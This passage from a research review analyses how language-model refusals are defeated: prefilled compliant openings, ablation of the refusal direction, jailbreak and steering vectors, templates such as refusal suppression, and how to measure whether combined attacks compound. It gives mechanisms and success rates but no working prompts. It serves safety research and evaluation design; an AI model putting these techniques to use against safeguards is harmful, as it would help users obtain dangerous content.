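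Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People writing example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally write ones that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. RLHF scores the model's own answers, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, harmful continuations rarely appear and so are rarely penalized.

Prefilled openings remain a weak point in recent models. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 open models with 23 kinds of opening, each in five variants. The main test used 179 unambiguously harmful requests and counted a success only when two judge models agreed. At least one opening worked on nearly 100% of requests for almost all of the large recent models, and on 75% for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no safer than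 smaller ones in the same family.

The prefilling attack makes 115 attempts per request, which inflates its success rate. Struppek and colleagues controlled for this by also sending each plain request 115 times. Without prefilling, most of the large recent models gave harmful answers to far fewer requests, though DeepSeek-R1 still did so for 83% of them. The number of attempts also helps explain why prefilling looks so much more effective here than in the tests by Kuo and colleagues.

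How shallow safety fine-tuning is depends on the training method. According to *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), standard DPO makes harmful tokens less probable well into a response, with an average suppression of 3.3 on the paper's scale between the 20th and 100th tokens. Training in stages raised this to 9.0 and made the models more resistant to prefilling.

Gemma 2 9B can resist a harmful request even when its answer doesn't open with a refusal. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) applied a modified directional ablation after the model's last layer, which removed the refusal from the start of its answers. In 116 of 240 cases the model went on to deflect, for example by explaining that the request was harmful, and the attack success rate stayed near 14%.

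### Inside a prefilled response

None of this shows what happens to the model's recognition that a request is harmful. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) looked for that recognition in four small chat models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Phi-3 families. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, prefilling a short compliant opening cut refusals from 100% of harmful requests to 3%. Of 48 sampled answers that were not refusals, 45 were coherent and harmful.

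Kwon trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to activations, to separate harmful from harmless requests at the last token of the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmful requests that Qwen answered under the prefilling attack scored 0.975 on average, compared with 0.966 for harmful requests it refused without the attack and 0.055 for harmless ones. Prefilling could not have lowered these scores, because the prefilled words come after the prompt and a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The scores do show that the model had a strong signal of harm on the requests it then answered.

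The signal also remains available later in the response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes re-inserting, partway through a response, the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. Activations at those tokens clearly separated harmful from harmless responses, and the separation became clearer as the response grew longer. Activations on the response's own text separated them much less well.

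Kwon then tried to restore refusal without removing the prefilled opening. The main results for Qwen2.5 1.5B are below. The harm direction is the one the probe uses, so it comes from the same contrast as the refusal direction.

| Change made during the prefilled response | Harmful requests refused | Refused under a matched control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | – |
| Add the harm direction to the response tokens | 48% | 14%, with random directions |
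| Add the average difference between refusing and complying states | 74% | 0%, with a random vector |
| Block early response tokens from attending to the prefilled words | 24% | 1%, blocking as much attention elsewhere |

The timing of these changes made a large difference. In a separate comparison, adding the harm direction over the first half of a short response window restored refusal to 42%, as much as adding it throughout. Adding it over the second half restored refusal to only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it at the first position alone restored refusal to 9%. Blocking attention late in the response had almost no effect. This fits the shallow-alignment account, but the outcome depends on several early tokens, not only the first.

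When Kwon replaced the entire vector at the start of the response with an average vector from harmful requests, refusal returned to 100%. A control using an average vector from harmless requests had the same effect, so the result shows only that a large enough disturbance disrupts the continuation.

The most informative control used the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has no safety fine-tuning. Blocking early attention to the prefilled words cut its harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The 7-billion-parameter pretrained version behaved similarly. Kwon concludes that prefilling works mainly because the model continues the text it appears to have started. Safety fine-tuning affects what happens when the prefill no longer steers the output, since the chat model then tends to refuse, which the pretrained model was never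 trained to do.

The content of the opening matters too. When Kwon prefilled responses to harmful requests with an equally compliant opening that promised a poem, the model rarely refused, but none of its answers contained harmful procedures.

These experiments leave much of the effect unexplained. Blocking attention restored refusal on only about a quarter of requests, and the result didn't replicate cleanly on the 7-billion-parameter chat model. Prefilling was also less effective on larger models. The 7-billion-parameter model still refused 24% of requests, and a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 refused 15%.

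### Do jailbreak prompts suppress the refusal direction?

Unlike prefilling, a jailbreak prompt can change how the model represents the request. The simplest hypothesis is that successful prompts reduce the activations' component along the refusal direction, and so have a similar effect to directional ablation, which edits the activations directly.

The most direct support comes from Arditi and colleagues, who found that an optimised suffix suppresses this direction. A random suffix did not, so extra text alone is unlikely to explain the drop. However, they tested only one optimised suffix on one model with 1.8 billion parameters.

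*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) extended the question to 26 types of jailbreak, including role-play, odd formats and GCG suffixes. For each type that worked, Ball and colleagues subtracted the average activation on requests without the jailbreak from the average on the same requests with it. The resulting jailbreak vectors were fairly similar within each of four models, with mean cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. On three of the four, the vectors also pointed away from the refusal direction, which the paper calls the harmfulness vector.

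Ball and colleagues then subtracted each vector from the model's activations during jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. A vector from one type of jailbreak usually stopped the other types too. On Vicuna 13B, for example, the average success rate fell from 100% to about 2%, compared with 66% after subtracting a random vector. They take this as evidence that the different types share a mechanism.

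That inference is weaker than it looks, because subtracting a vector that points away from the refusal direction pushes the model towards refusal. A strong enough push will make a model refuse almost anything, however the jailbreak worked. The intervention was also not very precise, since it lowered Qwen1.5 14B's MMLU score by 16 points. Better evidence comes from a follow-up test that removed the component along the refusal direction from the jailbreak vectors before subtracting them. Jailbreak success was then 48% on Vicuna 13B and 30% on Qwen, compared with 2% and 0.1% for the full vectors. Most of the vectors' ability to restore refusal on Vicuna therefore came from that component.

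How much a jailbreak lowers the component poorly predicts whether it succeeds. Rewriting requests as poems lowered the component more than nearly any other method, yet succeeded on only 30% to 63% of requests. A role-play template lowered the component less on Qwen but succeeded on 96% of requests.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested two models on harmful requests paraphrased to look harmless, which succeeded 70% of the time on both. Refusal-related units changed little when the models still refused a disguised request, but changed more when the request succeeded. Harm-related units responded differently in the two models, so the same explanation may not apply to both.

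### Shared directions and separate features

Kirch and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Ball and colleagues. They trained probes on their 10,800 jailbreak attempts to predict from the last prompt token whether an attempt would succeed. On new examples of attack methods seen in training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and over 80% on three of the five models. When they left one attack method out of training, average accuracy on that method was typically under 70%, and often below the 50% expected from guessing. Ministral, which had the least safety training, was the exception.

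The features the probes had learned causally affected compliance. Changing activations in the direction that a small nonlinear probe associated with attack success raised average compliance with plain harmful requests from 21% to 41%. With linear probes, compliance reached only 28%. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features, many of them nonlinear.

However, Ball and colleagues compared requests with and without a jailbreak, which shows the jailbreak's average effect, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful attempts with failed ones. If one template succeeds far more often than another, a probe can do well just by recognising the template, which is useless or misleading on a new one. One would therefore expect the probes not to transfer, even if all the attacks also lowered the same refusal signal. Kirch and colleagues say that universal features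 may exist which their probes could not find.

Dang and Ngo tested eight templates and found that the resulting shifts in activations were poorly aligned with one another, with a mean cosine similarity of about 0.3, but that every template lowered the activations' component along the refusal direction.

A small calculation shows that these facts fit. Suppose the shifts are equally long and have nothing in common except their component along the refusal direction. A cosine of 0.3 between any two of them then requires each to have a cosine of −√0.3, or about −0.55, with that direction. Averaging four shifts cancels part of the unrelated remainder, so the average lines up better:

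−√0.3 / √(0.3 + 0.7/4) ≈ −0.79

For a jailbreak direction built from four of the templates, Dang and Ngo measured −0.72 on Qwen2.5 7B and −0.82 on Gemma 2 9B, close to this prediction. They measured only −0.30 on Llama 3.1 8B, so the refusal direction can't be the main thing the templates share in that model. Dang and Ngo took these measurements after the last layer, while Ball and colleagues worked in the middle layers. There, removing the refusal component made the jailbreak vectors only slightly less similar to each other, which again suggests that they share something else.

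The evidence suggests that successful prompts usually lower the refusal signal, and that each also has other effects, some specific to the method and the model.

### What this predicts for combined attacks

Suppose a prompt moves an activation from h to h + d. Directional ablation then removes the component along the refusal direction r from both parts, so that only

d′ = d − (r·d)r

remains of the prompt's effect. If prompts defeat refusal purely by lowering the component along r, then d′ is irrelevant to refusal, and adding a jailbreak prompt to a fully ablated model should gain nothing. This is saturation. If prompts also work by other routes, d′ still matters and the combination can beat ablation alone. The calculation treats a single layer in isolation, and later layers may respond to d′ in ways it doesn't capture.

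Geometry alone can't distinguish between the two, because even a shift with a cosine of −0.8 to the refusal direction keeps 60% of its length after ablation. The closest thing to a direct test of d′ comes from Ball and colleagues, who removed the refusal component from their vectors. Subtracting the resulting vectors still stopped more jailbreaks than subtracting random vectors did, both on Vicuna 13B (48% jailbreak success against 66%) and on Qwen (30% against 61%). This suggests some refusal-relevant effect outside the direction, so prompts should sometimes add to the effect of ablation, by amounts that differ between models. Judging by the one suffix studied closely, optimised suffixes look the most likely to be redundant.

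Prefilling acts separately, after the model has processed the prompt, but it can still be redundant with ablation. If ablation already makes nearly every answer open compliantly, the first factor in the equation for a response is close to 1, and prefilling can raise it only slightly. If many answers still open with a refusal after ablation, prefilling can replace those openings. Because the two factors multiply, the gains should be largest where prefilling supplies a compliant opening and ablation stops the model from returning to refusal later.

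## When two interventions compound, and how to measure it

Two attacks can look far stronger together than apart even when each does exactly what it would have done alone. A simple threshold model shows how. Suppose a model computes an internal score for each request, refuses whenever the score is above a cut-off, and otherwise gives a harmful answer. Let the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean 2 above the cut-off. The attack success rate (ASR) is then the share of the distribution that lies below the cut-off:

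ASR = Φ(−2) ≈ 2.3%

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

An activation edit that lowers every score by 1 raises the ASR to Φ(−1), or 15.9%, and so does a jailbreak prompt that lowers every score by 1. Together they lower every score by 2, and the ASR rises to Φ(0), or 50%. The edit lowers the score by the same amount with or without the prompt. Yet the model refuses 84% of requests under either attack alone and only 50% under both, so it looks as if the model can resist one attack but not the combination.

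The jump occurs because the first shift pushes the thin tail of the distribution past the cut-off, while the second pushes part of the thick middle past it. If the mean starts only 0.5 above the cut-off, the same two shifts give 31% with no attack, 69% with either attack alone and 93% with both, so the second attack adds less than the first. Two models can therefore show opposite patterns under the same attacks just because one refused more firmly at the start.

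There is some evidence that real models behave like this. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example answers in the voice of a persona, such as a psychopathic one, while steering it towards or away from that persona. They then measured the probability p that it would answer a yes-or-no question as the persona would. The two influences added up in log-odds:

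log(p / (1 − p)) = b + a·m + γNᶜ

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a, b, c and γ are fitted constants. The predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Near the point where p crosses 50%, a small change in m or N could flip the model's behaviour.

None of this involved refusing harmful requests, and the pattern did not hold at large steering strengths. On one other small model, steering had no clear effect. The study is good evidence that prompts and steering can act on a shared quantity, but it only suggests that refusal works the same way.

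### Three yardsticks

An interaction is the difference between a combined attack's effect and the effect predicted from its parts. The prediction requires a rule for combining the separate effects. We write p₀ for the ASR with no attack, and p₁ and p₂ for the ASR with each attack alone.

- Percentage-point addition predicts p₁ + p₂ − p₀.
- Independent success predicts 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), as if the attacks were two separate tries at the same request.
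- Log-odds addition applies the first rule to log(p / (1 − p)) instead of to p.

The threshold example, where the combined attack reaches 50%, comes out like this:

| Yardstick | Predicted ASR for both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point addition | 29.5% | +20.5 points |
| Independent success | 29.2% | +20.8 points |
| Log-odds addition | 60.4% | −0.42 |

The same four numbers are "more than additive" on two scales and "less than additive" on the third, although the attacks' effects add exactly inside the model. The log-odds interaction would be exactly zero if the scores followed a logistic distribution, which differs slightly in shape from the normal distribution. Nobody knows the true shape, so a log-odds interaction of a few tenths is weak evidence of a real interaction.

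A combined success rate far above the sum of the separate rates can still come from a threshold. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that two prompting methods succeeded on 3.2% and 2.0% of requests to a defended model when used separately, and on 22.0% when combined. It calls such combinations superadditive. If the defended model had answered 0.1% of the requests with no attack, the threshold model would predict about 21% for the pair.

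*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a less demanding criterion. It counts a pair of prompt transformations as synergistic if the pair beats the better of its two parts, and most of the 132 ordered pairs tested did not. This criterion shows whether the second step is worth adding for an attacker. It can't show that the parts reinforce each other, because a pair passes even if it gains only one point over the better part.

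Some pairs would compound on any of these scales. Suppose a harmful answer needs both a compliant opening, which the model produces 10% of the time, and a harmful continuation, which follows 20% of the time. The ASR is 2%. Prefilling supplies the opening and raises the ASR to 20%. An edit that raises the chance of a harmful continuation to 90% but doesn't change the openings raises the ASR only to 9%. Both together raise it to 90%, an interaction of +63 points or +2.0 in log-odds. A large positive interaction on both scales is much better evidence that two attacks remove different obstacles. The figures that Kuo and colleagues report for abliteration and prefilling on the 3-billion-parameter Llama give a far smaller interaction of +9 points or +0.6 in log-odds.

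### Why ablation can leave a prompt nothing to do

In the threshold model, each attack subtracts a fixed amount, whereas directional ablation sets the component along the refusal direction r to zero. If refusal depended only on that component, every request would then get the same score with or without a jailbreak prompt, which is the saturation described earlier. Arditi and colleagues ablate at every layer and every token, so a prompt that only lowers the component cannot regain its effect at a later layer. Kuo and colleagues edit one layer at a time, so a second attack can add more to the effect.

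Saturation can occur well below a 100% success rate, because setting a component to zero doesn't necessarily remove the behaviour. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that ablation leaves whatever level of the behaviour corresponds to a value near zero, and proposes instead moving the component to its average on examples without the behaviour. If zero is on the refusing side of a model's cut-off, the model still refuses after ablation. Adding a prompt that only lowers the component doesn't help, because ablation erases the prompt's contribution too.

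Steering loses part of its effect in the same way. If someone adds a steering vector v at strength α and then ablates r, the result is

h + αv − (r·(h + αv))r = [h − (r·h)r] + α[v − (r·v)r]

The first bracket is ordinary ablation. The second is the steering vector without its component along r. In the earlier toy model, r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 6). Steering with v = (−2, 1) gives (0, 7), and ablation turns that into (−3.36, 2.52). Ablation alone gave (−1.6, 1.2), so steering contributed (−1.76, 1.32), which is perpendicular to r. Ablation would have completely removed a steering vector parallel to r.

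Abliteration is only partly equivalent to continuous ablation when combined with steering. It stops the model's own blocks from writing along r, but it doesn't remove the r component of a steering vector added while the model runs. That component stays in the residual stream, where later layers can read it. Steering can therefore still raise or lower the refusal signal in an abliterated model, but not under continuous ablation.

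Expected saturation depends on how much of an attack works through r. When *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* removed the r component from the steering vectors, their average effect on ASR shrank by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models. Either most of the effect came from the rest of each vector, or later layers rebuilt the missing component.

### Missing cells, ceilings and small samples

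Measuring an interaction requires rates under four conditions: no attack, each attack alone, and both together. That paper's opening example gives three rates for Qwen 14B: 4% with no attack, 42% with steering, and 80% with steering plus a simple jailbreak template. The interaction also depends on the rate for the template alone. If that rate were 4%, the interaction would be +38 points; at 42% it would be zero, and at 60% it would be −18 points. The paper plots this rate later, but readers can't conclude from the headline numbers alone that the two attacks compound.

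A ceiling effect can obscure how two attacks interact even when a study measures all four conditions. On AdvBench requests to the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Kuo and colleagues measured compliance rates of 5% with no attack, 10% with prefilling, 97% with abliteration and 99% with both. Adding the two effects in percentage points predicts 102%, so the interaction on that scale had to be negative. Adding them in log-odds predicts 98.6%, which makes the interaction slightly positive. With so few refusals left, neither estimate is much evidence of how the attacks combine.

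Interactions also need far more data than single rates, because the errors of four cells pile up. With 100 requests in each cell, the threshold example's +20.5 points has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. Its log-odds interaction of −0.42 has a margin of about 1.6, mainly because the no-attack rate rests on two or three successes. With 400 requests the margins fall to about 7 points and 0.8. (These figures treat the cells as independent samples.)

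### What the judge counts

A response can fail to refuse without being harmful. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B away from refusal and scored the same responses in two ways. At one steering strength, phrase matching counted 82% as non-refusals, while the HarmBench classifier counted 50% as successful jailbreaks. With only 22 requests, the true jailbreak rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), one steering vector made Qwen2.5 7B comply fully with 2% of 50 requests and give incoherent partial answers to another 40%, so its attack success rate (ASR) is 2% or 42%, depending on whether partial answers count.

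Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *INSEP* that harm classifiers score evasive, off-topic and garbled replies as safe. If two combined attacks leave the model unable to write coherently, it can therefore look as if the model resisted them. This may explain some of the cases where two attacks score lower than one alone. To avoid this problem, they measure separately whether a reply is well formed and whether it answers the question.

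Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out how a judge's errors change the result:

measured ASR = TPR × true ASR + FPR × (1 − true ASR)

The errors of a fairly good judge can reverse the sign of an interaction, even when the judge is equally accurate in every cell. Suppose the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful responses it flags, is 90% in every cell, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless responses it flags, is 10%. The threshold example's rates of 2.3%, 15.9%, 15.9% and 50% then become 11.8%, 22.7%, 22.7% and 50%. The percentage-point interaction shrinks from +20.5 to +16.4, and the log-odds interaction changes from −0.42 to +0.44.

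A judge's accuracy often differs between cells. If the combined attack produces strange text that raises the FPR to 30% in that cell alone, the measured rate rises from 50% to 60%, and the extra 10 points look like synergy.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that such errors can be large. The study collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models under several attacks. On a balanced subset, the automated judges agreed with people only slightly more often than chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack and the model. People labelled only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, so the near-chance result applies to hard cases, not ordinary refusals. The counts in the paper imply that people found 78% of those flagged responses harmless, although its printed percentages are reversed.

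### One attempt or many

An attack with more tries has more chances to succeed. If each try works with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of K tries works with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which a new method scored 89% and GCG, the suffix search, scored 31%, but the new method had 392 sampled answers per request and GCG had one. An attack that works 1% of the time on each try succeeds on 98% of requests when it gets 392 tries.

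Repeated sampling alone is a strong baseline. When the same team sent plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with very random sampling, 83% of the requests got at least one answer that was counted as harmful. The team points out that many of those requests were not clearly harmful, so the figure exaggerates the danger. But an attack that gets 50 tries at the same requests has the same advantage, so its success rate should have to exceed 83%.

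The formula can mislead when some requests succeed more often than others. If every request works 2% of the time, 50 tries raise the success rate to 64%. If 2% of requests always work and the rest never do, the average is also 2%, but more tries don't raise it.

Budgets matter especially for the abliteration results of Kuo and colleagues, who set the best of up to 96 edits per request against one fixed prefilled opening. Against the 8-billion-parameter Llama with the SEAM safeguard, the best of 96 succeeded on 73% of BeaverTails requests. A single edit picked at random managed 4%, while a single edit chosen beforehand on other requests managed 58%. Most of the attack's strength therefore survives without a search on each request, but not without any search. (For TAR, another safeguard, the paper gives two different best-of-96 figures on HarmBench, 33% and 77%, so comparisons that rest on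 either are shaky.)

Allowing many tries per request can also hide an interaction. Suppose an edit alone works on 5% of tries and the same edit with a prompt works on 10%. After 96 independent tries, the edit alone succeeds on 99.3% of requests and the pair on nearly 100%, so the twofold difference is no longer visible. If only the combined attack gets repeated tries, the comparison overstates the interaction. Xiong and colleagues avoid this problem in their main comparison by running the same automated prompt search on steered and unsteered models. Their direct requests involve no search, though, so the gap between direct and searched requests reflects both better prompts and extra tries.

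### A sound four-cell experiment

A fair test gives each of the four cells the same number of attempts, K:

| | Ordinary request | Adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | K samples of the plain request | K prompts |
| Edited model | K edits | K pairs of edit and prompt |

The combined cell gets K edit-prompt pairs, not every pairing of K edits with K prompts. Researchers should tune each attack on requests kept separate from the test set, freeze it, and then use the same test requests, system prompt, sampling method and answer length throughout. They should report the single-try success rate, which shows how the attacks combine, and the best-of-K rate, which shows how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

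One control replaces the edit with an equally large edit in a random direction, and another replaces the adversarial prompt with harmless text of similar length. If the adversarial prompt increases the effect of the random edit as much as that of the real edit, the increase comes from general disruption rather than from removing refusal.

Scoring should separate refusals, incoherent or evasive replies, and harmful answers. People who don't know which cell a response came from should check a sample from every cell, including responses that the judge passed as safe. That gives a TPR and an FPR for each cell, and researchers can then correct the measured rate:

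true ASR = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The correction becomes unstable when the two error rates are close, and a judge that bad needs replacing. Each cell also needs a set of harmless requests to check whether the model still answers them coherently. To guard against lucky runs, Brugere and colleagues train each defence three times, estimate the attack direction three times, and test every pairing.

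Researchers should publish all four rates and report the interaction in both percentage points and log-odds. They should calculate uncertainty by resampling whole requests, so that the four results for each request stay together. They should also vary the strength of each attack and avoid settings where one attack alone succeeds nearly every time. If the results across the whole grid of strengths fit a model in which each attack, at a given strength, shifts a common score by a fixed amount, a threshold is enough to explain the jump. If the prompt adds nothing once the edit fully removes the component along r, even though the model still refuses many requests, saturation is the likelier explanation.

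## Steering combined with jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak prompt usually works better on a steered model than on an unsteered one, even when the steering was meant for something harmless. This doesn't by itself show that the two reinforce each other, and in much of the 2026 evidence the combined success rate is no higher than their separate effects predict on at least one scale. The best evidence of an interaction comes from steering meant to reduce needless refusals. It barely reduced refusals of harmful requests made without a jailbreak, but it made several models much easier to jailbreak.

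### Steering towards traits

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tests steering on six chat models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5. It uses nine vectors, each representing a trait such as sycophancy, openness or self-awareness. The vectors are built from pairs of multiple-choice examples that differ only in the letter of the chosen answer.

The models then received each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench in three forms: plain, in a prefix injection template with an instruction to start with a compliant sentence, and in a refusal suppression template with an instruction not to use apologies or the usual words of refusal. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer safe, jailbroken or incomprehensible. The ASR excludes incomprehensible answers, which were under 5% of the total in nearly every condition.

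Steering usually changed ASR by less than 15 points on plain requests, but some vectors raised it by more than 30 points when the request used a jailbreak template. The averages below cover all nine vectors at three positive and three negative strengths, and include both increases and decreases.

| Model | Plain request | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.7 points | 1.4 | 3.3 |
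| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

Most of the amplification is in the three larger Qwen models. On Gemma, refusal suppression barely changed the size of the steering effect, and on the smallest Qwen neither template increased it. The paper concludes that larger models are more sensitive to steering. The difference between models may also partly reflect how firmly each one refuses to begin with, as the threshold model would suggest.

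### The missing figure for Qwen 14B

In the Qwen 14B example, the ASR was 4% with no attack, 42% with self-awareness steering, and 80% with steering and a template. The study doesn't report the rate for the template alone, but it can't be far below 23%, because steering never raised the ASR by more than 57 points in the study. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) tested the same model with both templates and four other attacks. Using a different judge, they found that no attack exceeded 20.6% on the unsteered model.

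If the template's rate is 23%, adding percentage points predicts 42 + 23 − 4 = 61% for the pair. The observed rate is 80%, so the interaction is +19 points. Adding log-odds instead predicts 84%, slightly more than observed. A higher template rate would make the interaction smaller on both scales. The apparent collapse is therefore roughly what we would expect if the two interventions acted separately on one shared score.

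The 42% is also unusual. Li and Kasneci steered the same model with three vectors, including one for self-awareness, and at the strongest positive setting ASR on plain requests rose by an average of 5.2 points. If one vector had raised ASR by 38 points, the other two would have had to lower it by about 22 points combined, but the model almost never answered such requests without steering, so ASR had little room to fall. The judges differ, but the example is clearly an extreme case.

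Li and Kasneci also report how much steering changes ASR under each attack, which allows a broader check. Subtracting the change on plain requests gives the interaction in percentage points. The table shows this interaction for their averages over three vectors at a moderate positive strength. The persona template gives the model an amoral character to play, and AutoDAN is a search that evolves readable jailbreak prompts.

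| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | +5.4 points | +5.7 | −1.6 |
| Refusal suppression | +23.5 | +20.0 | +18.5 |
| Persona template | +14.8 | +32.0 | −7.0 |
| GCG suffix | +5.0 | +15.5 | +4.4 |
| AutoDAN | +15.6 | +35.3 | +6.3 |
| PAIR | +4.9 | +6.6 | +0.2 |

Most of these are positive, but a threshold effect would also make them positive, because the ASR for plain requests starts so close to zero. The variation between attacks is more informative. On Llama 3.1 8B, one combination does worse than the stronger of its two parts alone. Steering alone raised ASR by 8.0 points, but steering with the persona template reached at most 5.7%, because no attack exceeded 4.7% on the unsteered model and steering added only 1.0 point to the template's rate. One possible reason is that this template is old and widely published, so Llama's safety training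 may have taught the model to refuse whenever it appears.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

Why does sycophancy steering weaken refusal when some other traits strengthen it? The *Safety Pitfalls* team compared two numbers for each vector. One was its cosine similarity with the refusal direction r. The other was how steeply ASR rose with steering strength:

slope = [ASR(1.5) − ASR(−1.5)] / 3

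They then fitted a straight line for each model:

slope = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r)

With prefix injection, the line explained 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors (R²) in five of the six models. On Qwen 14B, γ₁ was −181, so a vector with a cosine of −0.1 with r would raise ASR by about 18 points more per unit of strength than a vector orthogonal to r, or about 54 points more from the lowest strength to the highest.

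The exception was Qwen 3B, with an R² of 0.02 under prefix injection. Steering barely changed the model's ASR there, so there was little variation to fit. With refusal suppression, the model's R² was 0.88.

Each line is fitted to only nine vectors. With nine points, a correlation of −0.93 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.70 to −0.99, so the true R² could be as low as about 0.5. But the same pattern appears across models and prompt forms, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

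A strong correlation doesn't show that the overlap with r causes the damage. In the removal test described earlier, taking out the r component only reduced the average effect on Qwen 14B under prefix injection from 20.6 points to 17.4.

These two results can both hold if overlap with r mostly correlates with another direction that causes more of the damage. Suppose every vector with a component *a* along r also has a component 5*a* along another direction, and both directions weaken refusal equally per unit. The cosine with r would then predict the damage almost perfectly, but removing the component along r would eliminate only a sixth of it.

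Li and Kasneci's results support this explanation, at least partly, over the idea that later layers rebuild what was removed. They restored most of the lost safety by removing a different, learned direction from the vector, which would be hard if later layers always undid such removals.

### Steering for compliance or JSON

To study innocent steering by a developer, Xiong and colleagues built a compliance vector from harmless instructions, each paired with a compliant reply and a refusal. To steer toward JSON output, they found the direction that separates requests for JSON from the same requests without that instruction. They then set each token's component along this direction to its average value on requests for JSON. The size of the edit therefore varies from token to token, unlike in ordinary steering.

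Both edits worked as intended on 100 harmless prompts. Compliance steering cut Gemma 7B's refusal rate from 18% to 1%, and JSON steering raised Llama 2 7B's share of valid JSON output from 61% to 74%.

The safety test used all 400 text requests in HarmBench, with the HarmBench classifier as judge. The jailbreak, CoP, was run separately against each model. The last two columns of the table give the combined rate predicted from the other three.

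| Model and steering | No attack | Steering | CoP | Both | Adding points | Adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, compliance | 0% | 16.0% | 77.0% | 94.3% | 93.0% | over 98% |
| Llama 2 7B, JSON | 0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 88.8% | 88.5% | over 98% |
| Llama 3 8B, compliance | 2.0% | 38.5% | 71.0% | 81.3% | 107.5% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, JSON | 2.0% | 20.0% | 71.0% | 79.5% | 89.0% | 96.8% |
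| Gemma 7B, compliance | 3.3% | 25.5% | 71.0% | 93.5% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Gemma 7B, JSON | 3.3% | 15.5% | 71.0% | 90.3% | 83.3% | 93.0% |

(Zero successes in 400 requests are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%, which gives the "over 98%" for Llama 2.)

Xiong and colleagues' results don't show that steering multiplies the effect of jailbreaks, although they call it a "force multiplier." On Llama 2, JSON steering adds 11.5 points without CoP and 11.75 points with it. Three of the six pairs are within about a point of simple addition, and the margins of error are 6 to 8 points. Both Llama 3 pairs fall short of addition, one of them by 26 points, and only Gemma with JSON steering slightly exceeds it. In log-odds, all six combinations have less effect than addition predicts. The Llama 2 and Gemma combinations look synergistic only when compared with the success rate expected from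 two independent tries, which they beat by 9 to 15 points.

(The paper also mentions success rates of nearly 99%, but the highest rate it measured is 94.25%. It prints the gain for the last row of the table as 9.25 points when the rates give 19.25.)

Steering can be a serious problem for a developer even if it doesn't multiply a jailbreak's success rate. CoP failed on 23% of requests to the original Llama 2, compared with 11% under JSON steering and 6% under compliance steering. The risk can also come from someone other than the developer. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) reports that poisoning the examples used to create a vector raised ASR by 19 to 51 points over a clean vector.

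The JSON results are a better test of accidental harm than the compliance results, because Xiong and colleagues chose the strength of compliance steering partly by looking for a low refusal rate on 100 harmful questions. A developer interested only in harmless requests would have no reason to do that.

### How far fifty requests can go

Xiong and colleagues also tried PAIR and TAP on Llama 2, using only 50 requests for each attack. The margins below are 95% intervals, calculated as if the steered and unsteered results were independent samples.

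| Attack and steering | Unsteered | Steered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, compliance | 10% | 20% | +10 ± 14 points |
| PAIR, JSON | 10% | 14% | +4 ± 13 |
| TAP, compliance | 20% | 34% | +14 ± 17 |
| TAP, JSON | 20% | 26% | +6 ± 16 |

None of these differences is clearly above zero. A paired test could detect smaller differences, because both models received the same requests. PAIR with compliance steering gained five successes, which would give a p-value of 0.06 at best, if no request went from success to failure. TAP with compliance steering gained seven, which would give 0.02 under the same assumption.

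If the differences are real, they are smaller than addition predicts. Compliance steering added 16 points on plain requests, and JSON steering added 11.5.

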